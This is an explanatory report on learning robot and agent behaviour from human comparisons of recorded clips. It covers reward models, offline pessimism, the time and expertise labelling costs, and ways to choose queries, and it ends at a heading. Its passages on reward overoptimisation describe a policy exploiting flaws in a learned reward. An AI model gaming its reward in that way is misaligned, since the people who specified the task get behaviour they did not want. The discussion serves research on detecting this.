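# Query-efficient preference-based reinforcement learning from offline datasets

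## What does it mean to learn behaviour from comparisons of recorded clips?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act when nobody can write down a numerical score for good behaviour. A person watches pairs of short clips and says which clip in each pair shows better behaviour. A program fits a scoring function to those answers and then searches for behaviour that scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) applied the method to video games and simulated robots using deep neural networks. In the offline version, all the behaviour data comes from existing recordings, and the machine tries nothing new while it learns. Query-efficient methods aim to do this with as few human answers as possible.

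### A robot arm and its recordings

Suppose a laboratory has several years of recordings of a robot arm stacking cups, opening drawers and wiping counters with varying skill, and now wants the arm to carry a full cup to a shelf. The arm's *state* at each instant is everything the sensors measure, such as its joint angles and the position of the cup. An *action* is the motor command at that instant, and physics, with some randomness, determines the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions.

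Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a *reward*, a number for every step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away is multiplied by about 0.61. The aim is a policy with the highest possible expected return, and the *suboptimality* of a learned policy is the gap between its expected return and that of the best policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward as defining what the arm should do and the algorithm as determining how.

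It is hard to write a good reward for this task by hand. A point for each cup on the shelf doesn't account for spills, and with a penalty for spills the arm may learn never to lift the cup. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The laboratory's recordings contain no rewards, but the laboratory can cut them into *segments*, often about 50 steps long, show two of them to a person and ask which is better. That request is a *query*, the answer is a *label*, and the number of queries the laboratory can make is its *query budget*.

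### From a comparison to a reward

To get from labels to rewards, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In its basic form, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score R gives

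P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. The expression on the right is the logistic function of R₁ − R₂, which equals one half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as R₁ − R₂ increases. Elo ratings in chess likewise convert a difference in points into a probability of winning.

The *reward model* is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number. For each query, the program sums the network's outputs over each clip, computes the probability above and compares it with the label. The cross-entropy loss measures the error. For a clear preference, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the model's predicted probability for the person's answer.

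If two clips have predicted totals of 3.0 and 2.0, the difference is 1.0, and the model gives clip 1 a probability of 0.731 of being preferred. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the person prefers clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all labels, and lowering the loss in the second case requires narrowing or reversing the gap between the totals. A label's effect on the gap is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the clip the person didn't choose, so a label preferring clip 2 has about 2.7 times the effect of one preferring clip 1 (0.731 against 0.269).

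The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Totals of 103.0 and 102.0 would also give 0.731, so labels on clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues normalise the predicted rewards to an average of zero. A larger difference raises the probability. Totals of 30 and 20 give 0.99995, which implies a person who almost never makes a mistake. Real people make mistakes even on obvious pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. Under that assumption, the 0.731 becomes 0.708, and no prediction can exceed 0.95.

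Christiano and colleagues also apply no discount inside a clip, which assumes that the person does not care when in the clip something good happens. They count a tie as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two totals together, and they discard pairs that the person cannot compare. Even with these choices, the model only approximates human judgement. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, uses Bradley-Terry but warns that unmodelled irrationality or bias in the person answering can lead to poor inferences about the reward.

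Each label also applies to a whole clip, while the reward model must assign a number to every step. If the better clip contains a smooth lift and then a small spill, the label alone doesn't show that the lift was good and the spill was bad. Learning this requires more comparisons, in which lifts and spills occur separately.

### The pipeline

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes the whole procedure for a fixed set of recordings. For the robot arm, it would work as follows.

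1. A program draws many pairs of segments from the recordings, scores each pair by how useful an answer about it would be, and picks the best. The scoring formula is the *selection rule*. It often relies on a *reward ensemble*, several reward models trained on the same labels, whose differences indicate where the labels have not yet settled the matter.
2. A person watches the two clips and answers.
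3. The program refits the reward model to all the labels so far and returns to the first step, until the query budget runs out.
4. The program runs the reward model over every recorded step and writes the predicted reward next to it.
5. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm computes a policy from the recordings as if the predicted rewards were real.

In the fourth step, a few answers determine the rewards for the whole dataset. In one maze task, Shin and colleagues collected 15 labels, five on random pairs and ten on chosen ones, and used the resulting reward model to assign rewards to a million recorded steps. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows ten queries with 50-step segments on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, so the labeller sees at most 1,000 steps. The network extrapolates every other reward in the dataset. The fifth step then searches for behaviour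 with high predicted reward, including behaviour whose reward the network overestimates. The resulting failure, in which predicted reward rises but real performance does not, is called *reward overoptimisation*.

### Why learning from recordings needs pessimism

The fifth step would be hard even with perfect rewards. In offline reinforcement learning the dataset is fixed, and the learned policy acts in the real world only after training ends. The goal is usually to do better than the recordings by joining pieces of different trajectories, which is less cautious than copying them. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and could learn from these to make a soup with onions and carrots. Shin and colleagues did something similar in simulation, using recordings of a robot travelling between random points in an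 open maze. No segment contained a full circuit, but with human labels that favoured anticlockwise motion, the pipeline still produced a policy that circled the maze anticlockwise.

Joining pieces means estimating what would happen under actions that nobody took in quite that situation. A small error leads the arm into a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next error is more likely. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about imitation. Even if the dataset included the correct action for every recorded state, the worst-case limit on mistakes would grow with the square of the number of steps. If the learner could also act to reach new states and be given the correct actions there, the limit would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, and leaving out a constant, the first limit is 25 mistakes and the second is half a mistake.

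A rarely tried action can also look best by luck. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) isolates this problem in its simplest form, a single choice among actions. Suppose the arm can grip the cup in two ways, a good grip with a true average reward of 0.5 that appears in 100 recordings, and a bad grip with a true average of 0 that appears once. If the reward of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 1, the bad grip's recorded reward will exceed the good grip's recorded average about 31% of the time. With twenty such bad grips in the dataset, at least one will almost certainly look better than the good grip. If the arm could still practise, it would try that grip again and correct the error, but offline it gets no new attempts.

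The standard remedy is *pessimism*, which means judging each action by a low estimate of its value, with a larger deduction where there is less data. Deducting two standard errors from each average lowers the good grip's estimate by 0.2 and the bad one's by 2.0, and the chance that the single bad grip ranks first falls to about 1%. Jin and colleagues note that this deduction is the exploration bonus of ordinary reinforcement learning with its sign flipped. The bonus favours actions with little data because trying them brings information, which a learner that cannot act has no way to collect.

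They also prove that if pessimism's deductions are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the learned policy's suboptimality is at most twice the sum of the deductions along the best policy's path. Sparse data elsewhere do not weaken this guarantee. The recordings therefore need to contain the states and actions that a good policy would meet, a property called *coverage*, but they need not show everything the arm could do. One common measure of coverage is at most the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the dataset contains them. If the best way of carrying the cup spends 10% of its steps in a posture that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, the ratio there is 100. If the posture never occurs in the recordings, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on suboptimality. When coverage is good and the dynamics and rewards are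 linear in known features, Jin and colleagues show that the limit on suboptimality shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trajectories, so four times as many recordings halve it.

When rewards come from labels, both the outcome of an action and the value of that outcome are uncertain. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to both. The method scores each policy by its worst result across all the environment models and rewards that remain plausible given the data, then chooses the policy with the best score.

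### Three settings that share a name

The literature is loose with the word "offline", and a saving in labels under one arrangement may mean little under another.

In online preference learning, people label behaviour while the machine is still acting. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a loop that collects trajectories with the current policy, asks for preferences, fits the reward and improves the policy. Christiano and colleagues worked this way. If their policy exploited a flaw in the learned reward, the resulting behaviour could appear in later clips, where a person could mark it down. They report that collecting labels during training prevented such exploitation. Some online methods keep old experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, classes these as offline because the buffer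 reduces the need for interaction. Under the stricter definition of Levine and colleagues, they are not offline, because the buffer keeps growing as the machine acts.

In a different arrangement, the learner starts with recordings and a fixed set of labels. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call this the standard offline setting in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. The learner can't request more labels or choose which clips are compared, so a method can be efficient only by learning more from the labels it has.

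This report mainly covers the case in which a laboratory has unlabelled recordings and a person who can still answer questions about them. Shin and colleagues posed the problem, and Pace and colleagues formalised it as reaching a given suboptimality, with high probability, using as few queries as possible. The algorithm of Yang, Hu and colleagues takes the maximum number of queries as an input, selects one comparison at a time, and retrains after each answer. The person usually sees only recorded segments, though Pace and colleagues also show clips simulated with a model learned from the recordings.

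The labeller's answers in this setting give more information about the reward but add no new recordings. Pace and colleagues therefore measure progress against the policy that the same recordings would yield if the true reward were known. They do not aim to beat that policy, although they note that it is not a strict limit. If the arm never came near the shelf in any recording, the laboratory can learn from its labeller that a cup on the shelf is better than a cup on the counter, but still have no evidence about how to get the cup there.

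## Why are human answers the expensive part?

A laboratory that owns years of recordings has already paid for them, and a program can reread a million recorded steps for each new task. But a person has to give each label, and labels for one task are of little use for the next. The expense depends on who can answer. Contractors who judge video games cost little, but specialists who judge hospital records, or a paralysed person who judges a robot helper, may have very little time or energy to give.

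### Minutes, money and expertise

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared clips one to two seconds long, taking 3 to 5 seconds per query on average. Each simulated robot task used 700 human labels and each Atari game used 5,500, and the labeling took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 labels, which the researchers themselves gave in less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of what the learner did. Judging all of it would have been impractical, because such systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

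Christiano and colleagues also estimated the cost of labelling. Five hours at the US minimum wage came to about $36, while a day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. The prices are old, but the argument is still a fair challenge to research on query efficiency, because halving the number of queries saves only about $18 if anyone can answer them and each answer takes a few seconds.

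Saving labels matters much more when only a specialist can answer. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 25,370 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to learn a reward for choosing doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The records show who survived, but survivors can differ greatly in their complications and long-term outlook, and judging those differences takes a clinician. Tan and colleagues describe preference labels in healthcare as costly and hard to collect at scale. Their three clinicians reviewed 150 discharge summaries, fewer than one for every hundred stays, to check scores that a language model had assigned.

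Pace and colleagues also test their method on sepsis, but in a simulator with 10,000 recorded episodes. The hidden reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies, so a program can answer every query. The experiment measures how many answers the method needs, but not what a clinician's answers would cost.

Some questions can be answered only by the person the robot will serve. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave around them, including how fast it should move and how far away it should stay. A person with a spinal cord injury may want the robot to approach slowly and keep clear of the wheelchair, and this can't be determined from another user's answers. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped each session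 after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and by then participants had completed 41 on average, or one every 44 seconds. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. The study used this exhaustive procedure and did not test a method that picks only the most useful pairs, although Shankar and colleagues believe that even those methods are too demanding for such users.

Fatigue also limits studies with healthy volunteers. *CRED* (2026), a study of active preference learning, asked 25 people six queries per task and limited the number of methods it compared to avoid tiring them. *PAWS* (2026) asked ten people for 50 comparisons on each of two simulated robot-arm tasks, for a total of 500 human labels per task.

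A new task requires new human answers, even when the same person is available to give them. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang and colleagues first train on recordings without rewards to learn a general description of how behaviour unfolds, which can serve many tasks. They then need preference labels to specify each task. If the robot-arm laboratory moves from carrying cups to opening drawers, it can reuse the recordings and what it learned from them about motion, but someone has to compare clips again.

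### Why each answer teaches little

A *bit* is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, start from the fact that a two-way answer can never carry more than one bit. It often carries less. If the reward model gives the first clip a probability p of winning, the answer contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

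bits. This equals 1 when p is 0.5, 0.84 when p is 0.731, as in the earlier example, and 0.29 when p is 0.95. A nearly certain answer takes the person's time and changes little. Human error lowers the limit further. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, then one in twenty is wrong, and no answer can carry more than about 0.71 bits about the person's real preference.

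Ten answers to two-way questions have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A program that always starts from the same point can therefore produce at most 1,024 different reward models after ten queries, however many recordings it has. Everything else about the reward must come from the network's design and the structure of the data.

Each of these bits is also spread over many steps. Two 50-step clips contain 100 steps, so the answer provides at most a hundredth of a bit per step on average. The earlier clip with a lift and a spill illustrates the *credit-assignment problem*, the difficulty of working out which steps earned the preference. Suppose lifting the cup has unknown reward L, spilling has unknown reward S, and everything else has zero reward. If a person prefers a clip with one lift and one spill to a clip in which the arm stands still, this implies only that L + S > 0. The values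 L = 3 and S = −2 fit, but so do L = −1 and S = 2, which would reward the arm for spilling. If the person then prefers a clean lift to a lift with a spill, S must be negative, and L must be positive to outweigh it.

In this example, two well-chosen answers settled the signs of two unknowns. A neural network has many more unknowns, and real clips usually differ in more than one way. With few answers, many rewards fit them all, and training may produce one that fails elsewhere in the dataset. Yang and colleagues saw this in simulated walking tasks, where the rewards learned from comparisons were clustered near the middle of their range and did not track the true rewards.

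The missing zero point of the reward also becomes a problem when comparisons stay within separate groups of clips. If the laboratory compares cup clips only with other cup clips, and drawer clips only with other drawer clips, it could add any constant to the reward of every step in the cup clips without changing the predictions. It therefore couldn't tell from its labels whether carrying a cup is better than opening a drawer. The laboratory needs some comparisons between the two groups, even if people find them harder to make.

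The size of a preference is harder to learn than its direction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.0 between the total rewards of two clips gives the better clip 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2.0 gives it 88%. The laboratory would need about 35 votes on a single pair to tell these gaps apart by two standard errors. A reward model pools evidence across many pairs, but this works only as well as the network generalises from one pair to another.

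Recordings contain much more information than human answers. In the hospital data of Tan and colleagues, each four-hour step records 48 clinical variables and the treatment given, and the next step records what followed. An algorithm can use this evidence about the effects of treatment under any reward. A dataset of a million steps contains 20,000 separate 50-step clips, which form about 200 million possible pairs. Even 500 labeled pairs cover at most 1,000 clips, or 5% of the data.

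### A study that timed each kind of answer

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) measured how long people took to answer queries, whereas most papers report how many queries a method used. The study used Car Racing, a simulated driving game in which a car should cover new stretches of track and stay off the grass. The researchers recorded 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each and used them to train a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what the player would see after each action. A person then drove inside this simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, which produced varied clips, including dangerous driving, without any new driving in the original game.

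The study compared several ways of getting a reward from a person. In one, the person labelled individual steps as good, neutral or unsafe. In another, the person compared two 20-step clips, with or without the option of calling them equal. In a third, the person also stated whether each clip was safe, which Kazantzidis and colleagues call a *justification*, and the program gave more weight to preferences based on safety. They also tested ReQueST, an older method that uses single-step labels but has a computer construct new clips between rounds of labelling. The table gives the time per answer and the number of answers used for each method's best model.

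| Method | Mean seconds per answer (standard deviation) | Answers | Minutes of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step labels, computer-made clips (ReQueST) | 1.66 (1.38) | 3,675 | 102 |
| Single-step labels, clips from a person's driving | 1.66 (1.38) | 2,205 | 61 |
| Comparisons without ties | 7.09 (6.47) | 500 | 59 |
| Comparisons with ties | 7.36 (5.45) | 500 | 62 |
| Comparisons with a safety justification | 7.88 (5.83) | 500 | 66 |

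Comparisons without ties needed 77% fewer answers than single-step labels on the same kind of clips, but took only two minutes less. Comparisons did lead to better driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues plotted performance against minutes of feedback, and after 20 minutes all the comparison methods scored considerably higher than single-step labels. A comparison with a justification took about half a second longer than one with ties. The car trained with justifications spent significantly less time on the grass than the cars trained on plain comparisons, but scored lower than the car trained on comparisons with ties.

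With ReQueST, the person spent less time answering than waiting for the computer. Each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to construct, and the safest and highest-scoring ReQueST model in the main comparison used 75 of them, so the person had to wait about 242 minutes in addition to 102 minutes of labelling. Replacing this computation with the person's own driving took five minutes. Any selection rule that refits its models after every answer can create a similar wait. A rule that saves ten queries but adds a minute of computing before each remaining query may take more of the person's time than it saves. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by running policy training, labelling and reward fitting in parallel, so contractors did not have to wait for the next model.

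The timing figures come mainly from one labeller playing one game, and the standard deviations are nearly as large as the means. A second labeller averaged 6.39, 7.48 and 8.09 seconds on the three kinds of comparison, close to the first labeller's times. A car trained on the second labeller's justified comparisons also scored similarly. When the researchers added potholes and other cars to the track, a justified comparison took 9.07 seconds and they used 1,500 of them, or about 3.8 hours of answering. Harder tasks can thus require more queries and more time per query.

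At 1.66 seconds per step, labelling a million-step dataset one step at a time would take 461 hours. Showing a person every 50-step clip once, in 10,000 pairs, would take about 20 hours at 7.09 seconds per pair, and probably more because the timed clips were shorter. A company could hire contractors for 20 hours, but three clinicians with other duties, or a user who tires within half an hour, could not do that much labelling.

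### When comparisons are cheap, and when counting them misleads

Comparisons became popular partly because the alternatives can be worse. A demonstration requires someone who can perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues point out that this is difficult for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. They also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores. When they trained reward models on the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparisons, the results on simulated robots were much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. This test shows that comparisons can be easier to learn from, but it doesn't measure how much effort they save people, because a program supplied the exact totals.

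People can still give ratings at a reasonable pace. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study of about an hour in which participants rated 159 clips of a simulated reaching arm and 115 of a hopping robot. Demonstrations can also be quick when the person needs only arrow keys, as with the five minutes of driving in the Car Racing study. When a designer can list the few settings that matter, asking about them directly may be fastest. The participants with paralysis took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average to fill in a questionnaire about the kitchen robot, compared with 30 minutes for an incomplete set of comparisons. However, Shankar and colleagues note that people differ in what they mean by words like "slow".

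Even among comparisons, one query can take far more human time than another. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time just to understand a short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The reward model learned more from each longer clip but less per frame. They therefore chose about the shortest length at which the linear growth had begun. The study of ratings used clips of up to 200 steps, on the grounds that 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour properly. Earlier work had asked people to compare whole trajectories, and Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. Counting queries alone would have made their method look much worse than the earlier work.

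Experiments with synthetic labels, which a program generates, can underestimate how many human queries are needed. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better because their instructions favoured an upright robot. On Atari, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Counts of successful labels can also understate the work, because people have to watch the clips they skip. In the Car Racing study, both labellers skipped 172 of the same 600 queries, often because the simulator had produced false images or because the case was ambiguous.

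Outside reinforcement learning, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues show that the type of question needing the fewest answers may not be the fastest to learn from. They measured how long people took to answer questions about whether words were positive or negative, then used simulated annotators to estimate how many answers a classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. Simple labels took 1,310 answers at 4.37 seconds each, or 95 minutes. Picking and labelling one word out of four took 468 answers at about 6.5 seconds each, or 51 minutes. Ranking and labelling four words needed only 191 answers, but at 17.3 seconds each they took 55 minutes, slightly longer than picking one. The researchers propose dividing a question's expected information by the expected time to answer it, then asking the question with the most bits per second. In the word task, this reduced learning time by more than 57% compared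 with active learning from simple labels.

The measured times depend on the material being judged. A chatbot judgement takes nearly a minute, according to *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), and spoken reasons take about five times as long. Query counts are a fair way to compare the effort two methods require when people see similar clips, answer the same question and wait equally long with both. Otherwise, an experiment can give each method the same amount of time and compare the results. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this with expert users, who gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each of two tools. The tool for comparing groups of behaviours led to better policies than ordinary pairwise comparison in seven of ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17%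 of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

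## How does a fixed dataset change the choice of comparisons?

In online preference learning, the robot arm has to move before anyone can judge it. A program cuts the new movements into clips, and the person compares them. With a fixed dataset, all the clips exist before the first question, so choosing a comparison means searching through them. Machine-learning researchers call this *pool-based selection*, in which a program scores items from a fixed pool of unlabelled data and asks a person about the highest-scoring ones.

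### Where the clips come from

Christiano and colleagues drew their pairs from the current policy's behavior, so the clips changed as the policy improved. This is a handicap early in training because an untrained policy acts at random and, as *B-Pref* points out, its clips vary too little for a teacher to convey much by comparing them. Comparing clips of the arm twitching near its starting position, for example, won't teach it anything about cups. *PEBBLE* (2021), an online method, therefore first trains the policy on an artificial reward for reaching varied states, and a person starts comparing clips only afterward. A fixed dataset with years of mixed recordings offers that variety from the first question.

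Another option is to construct new clips for each query. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) tested this on simulated cars, a lunar lander and a ball-tossing robot. A program computes the controls for two trajectories so that the person's answer will be as informative as possible. This can produce behaviour that nobody has recorded, but constructing each query took 79 to 189 seconds on average, depending on the task. It also requires an accurate simulator or a real robot to carry out the motions, and Bıyık and Sadigh caution that the search itself might try unsafe inputs on safety-critical systems.

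*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) proposed taking clips from existing recordings and replaying them for comparison. The robot has already carried out every motion, so a comparison adds no physical risk and needs no simulator. A program can also score thousands of candidate pairs in parallel, without waiting for the robot to move.

The drawback of a fixed dataset is that the laboratory cannot ask about behaviour that nobody recorded. Suppose the arm always approaches the shelf from the left in the recordings, but the person would much prefer an approach from the right. No pair of clips can reveal that preference, because the person can only compare approaches from the left, by speed or smoothness. The reward model still outputs a number for approaches from the right, but there are no labels to check it against. This matters less if the policy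 is pessimistic, because it would avoid the unrecorded approach even if the reward were known. But the laboratory may never find out that it should record some approaches from the right.

Pace and colleagues recover part of this loss by showing people clips generated with a learned model of the environment. The model is learned from the same recordings, so it is least reliable where recordings are missing. Their method therefore lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain, which keeps the simulated clips close to recorded behaviour. When they removed this penalty in a small test problem, performance fell because the method was using queries on situations that the model predicted badly. Simulated clips might also help hospitals, which restrict access to patient records, because a synthetic patient may be easier to show to an expert.

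### Searching the pool

The 20,000 non-overlapping clips in a million-step dataset form about 200 million pairs. If clips can start at any step and overlap, there are nearly a million clips and about 500 billion pairs. However, much of the scoring work doesn't need to be repeated for each pair. Each reward model runs once over every step, and the program stores a total for each clip. Scoring a pair then takes only a few operations on the stored totals.

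Even so, most methods score only a random sample of pairs, which for most purposes works almost as well as scoring them all. If a program scores 10,000 random pairs, there is a 99.995% chance that at least one is in the best 0.1% of the pool, whatever the pool's size. Shin and colleagues note that the program can keep drawing random pairs until it reaches a time limit, then use the best one so far. Sampling works less well when the important clips are very rare. If only two of the 20,000 clips contain a spill, a sample of 10,000 pairs has about a 14% chance of missing both.

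Shin and colleagues call their method offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), and researchers usually compare later methods for the problem with it. OPRL begins with labels on random pairs, because a selection rule needs a reward model and the first reward model needs labels. They used five such pairs for their maze tasks and 50 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose state has 17 numbers instead of the maze's four.

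OPRL's reward ensemble has seven neural networks that start from different random weights, which is enough to make their rewards differ where the labels don't determine them. The program scores candidate pairs by these differences and trains the networks a little further after each answer. The remaining steps follow the pipeline in the first section.

The main experiments used an offline algorithm called *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) to compute the policy. AWR imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by a higher return than is usual from the same state. The weight is exp(A/β), where A is the return minus the usual return and β is a setting. An action gets about 2.7 times the weight of an average one if its return is β above usual, and about 0.37 times the weight if its return is β below.

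Shin and colleagues also tried replacing the seven networks with *dropout*, which takes less computation. A single network makes 30 predictions for each clip, with a different random part of its last layer switched off each time, and the spread of the predictions measures uncertainty.

### Two ways to score a pair

*Disagreement* is the variance of the reward models' votes. If a fraction p of the models predicts that the first clip will win, the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. Seven models can produce only four scores: 0, and about 0.12, 0.20 and 0.24 for splits of 6–1, 5–2 and 4–3. Many pairs in a large sample will therefore tie for the top score.

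*Information gain* uses the predicted probabilities themselves. If model i gives the first clip a probability pᵢ of winning, and p̄ is the average over all M models, then

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) × [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_M)],

where H is the number of bits that an answer carries on average, as defined in the previous section. The first term measures how uncertain the ensemble as a whole is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the models are individually, on average. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from the models contradicting one another, which an answer can reduce. The uncertainty that every model shares, because the two clips are about equally good, would remain after any answer.

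The table shows both rules applied to three pairs of clips, using an ensemble of four models. It also shows the variance of the predicted probabilities, which *SURF* (2022), an online method, uses instead of the variance of the votes.

| Predicted probability that the first clip wins | Disagreement (votes) | Variance of probabilities | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 0.71 |
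| 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.1519 | 0.56 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |

The pairs in the top and bottom rows tie on disagreement, but an answer about the top pair gives about 99 times as much information. Suppose that all four models start out equally credible and the person prefers the first clip. By Bayes' rule, the combined credibility of the first two models rises from 50% to 95% for the top pair, but only to 55% for the bottom pair. Vote counting even ranks the bottom pair above the middle pair, although an answer about the middle pair would give nearly 80 times as much information. Ranking the three pairs by the variance of the probabilities gives the same order as ranking them by information gain.

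If all four models predicted 0.5, the answer would be completely unpredictable, but the information gain would be zero because the models all make the same prediction. A rule that looks only for unpredictable answers would choose this pair. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for choosing queries, describes this fault in an older rule called *volume removal*. That rule looks for questions whose possible answers are equally likely, and it often presents people with two very similar trajectories. Researchers introduced information gain into robotics partly to avoid this.

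Information gain also has a weakness, because it assumes the predicted probabilities are accurate. As the previous section explained, comparisons reveal the direction of a preference much more readily than its size. After five labels, one network may predict 0.95 and another 0.55 simply because the first outputs larger rewards. Vote counting ignores such differences in confidence, which may be why it sometimes does better in practice.

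Both rules also optimize only the next question. The best next question is not always the best start to a series, but Bıyık and colleagues note that planning a whole adaptive series is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

### Asking several questions at once

When Shin and colleagues tried OPRL with volunteers, waiting for refitting between answers proved impractical, so they collected answers to random pairs in advance and used the selection rules to choose among those pairs. Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE method also trains a new set of value functions after each answer. To reduce the computation, they score only a sample of segments and share all but the last layer across the networks in the ensemble.

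Another remedy is to choose a *batch* of pairs, collect all the answers and then refit once. Several people can work through a batch at the same time if they want the same behaviour. In Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, batches of ten reduced the average computing time per query to between 3.8 and 5.7 seconds. For the ball-tossing robot, 100 queries would take about four hours of computing one at a time and under seven minutes in batches. Part of this saving arose because the batch methods chose from a pool of 500,000 pairs sampled in advance, while the one-at-a-time method constructed each query from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the comparison.

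The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the ten pairs with the highest scores, but these are often nearly identical. If the most informative pair shows the arm lifting a cup quickly and slowly, the next nine may show the same two lifts starting a few steps later. In the four-model example, a pair with predictions of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 can only help distinguish the first two models from the last two, which is one bit of information. Ten copies of that pair therefore yield at most one bit in total, although their separate scores add up to 7.1. Asking about that pair once, and then about a pair that distinguishes the first and third models from the second and fourth, would yield 1.43 bits from two answers.

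Bıyık and Sadigh tested several ways of keeping a batch varied. Each starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs and reduces them to ten. One method groups the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each. A variant does the same using only the pairs at the outer edge of the set. A third, *successive elimination*, repeatedly takes the two most similar pairs and discards the lower-scoring one until ten remain. On a simple test system with noisy answers, all three methods learned the reward significantly better than simply using the ten top-scoring pairs, and successive elimination did best on average. Choosing one pair at a time learned the reward even better from the same number of answers, so on this system the batch methods shortened the wait but required more questions. On the lunar lander and the ball-tossing robot, the batch methods outperformed one-at-a-time selection,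 probably because the program that constructed queries from scratch often settled on poor ones.

These methods need a measure of how similar two queries are. Bıyık and Sadigh used a few hand-chosen features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane. With a neural reward model and raw sensor readings, the laboratory would first have to find such a measure. Two clips with similar joint angles may still differ in the one respect that matters, such as whether the cup is upright.

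*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses batches of queries in online learning. The policy acts for a while without feedback as the method collects a temporary pool of trajectory pairs, and people then compare the most informative pairs in parallel. The method selects these pairs by *D-optimal design*, a technique from the statistics of experiments. In its standard form, each query is represented by a vector x, the difference between the features of its two trajectories. The designer chooses the queries that maximise the determinant of a matrix V, the sum of the products xxᵀ plus a small starting matrix. A larger determinant corresponds to a smaller volume of plausible rewards. With two features and the identity as the starting matrix, two copies of the query (1, 0) give a determinant of 3, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 4. The criterion thus favours varied queries without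 a separate rule for removing duplicates.

Batches make the most sense when refitting is slow, several people can answer, or a specialist has a fixed appointment. Early answers tend to change the reward model more than later ones, so Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time.

### Learning behaviour that no recording contains

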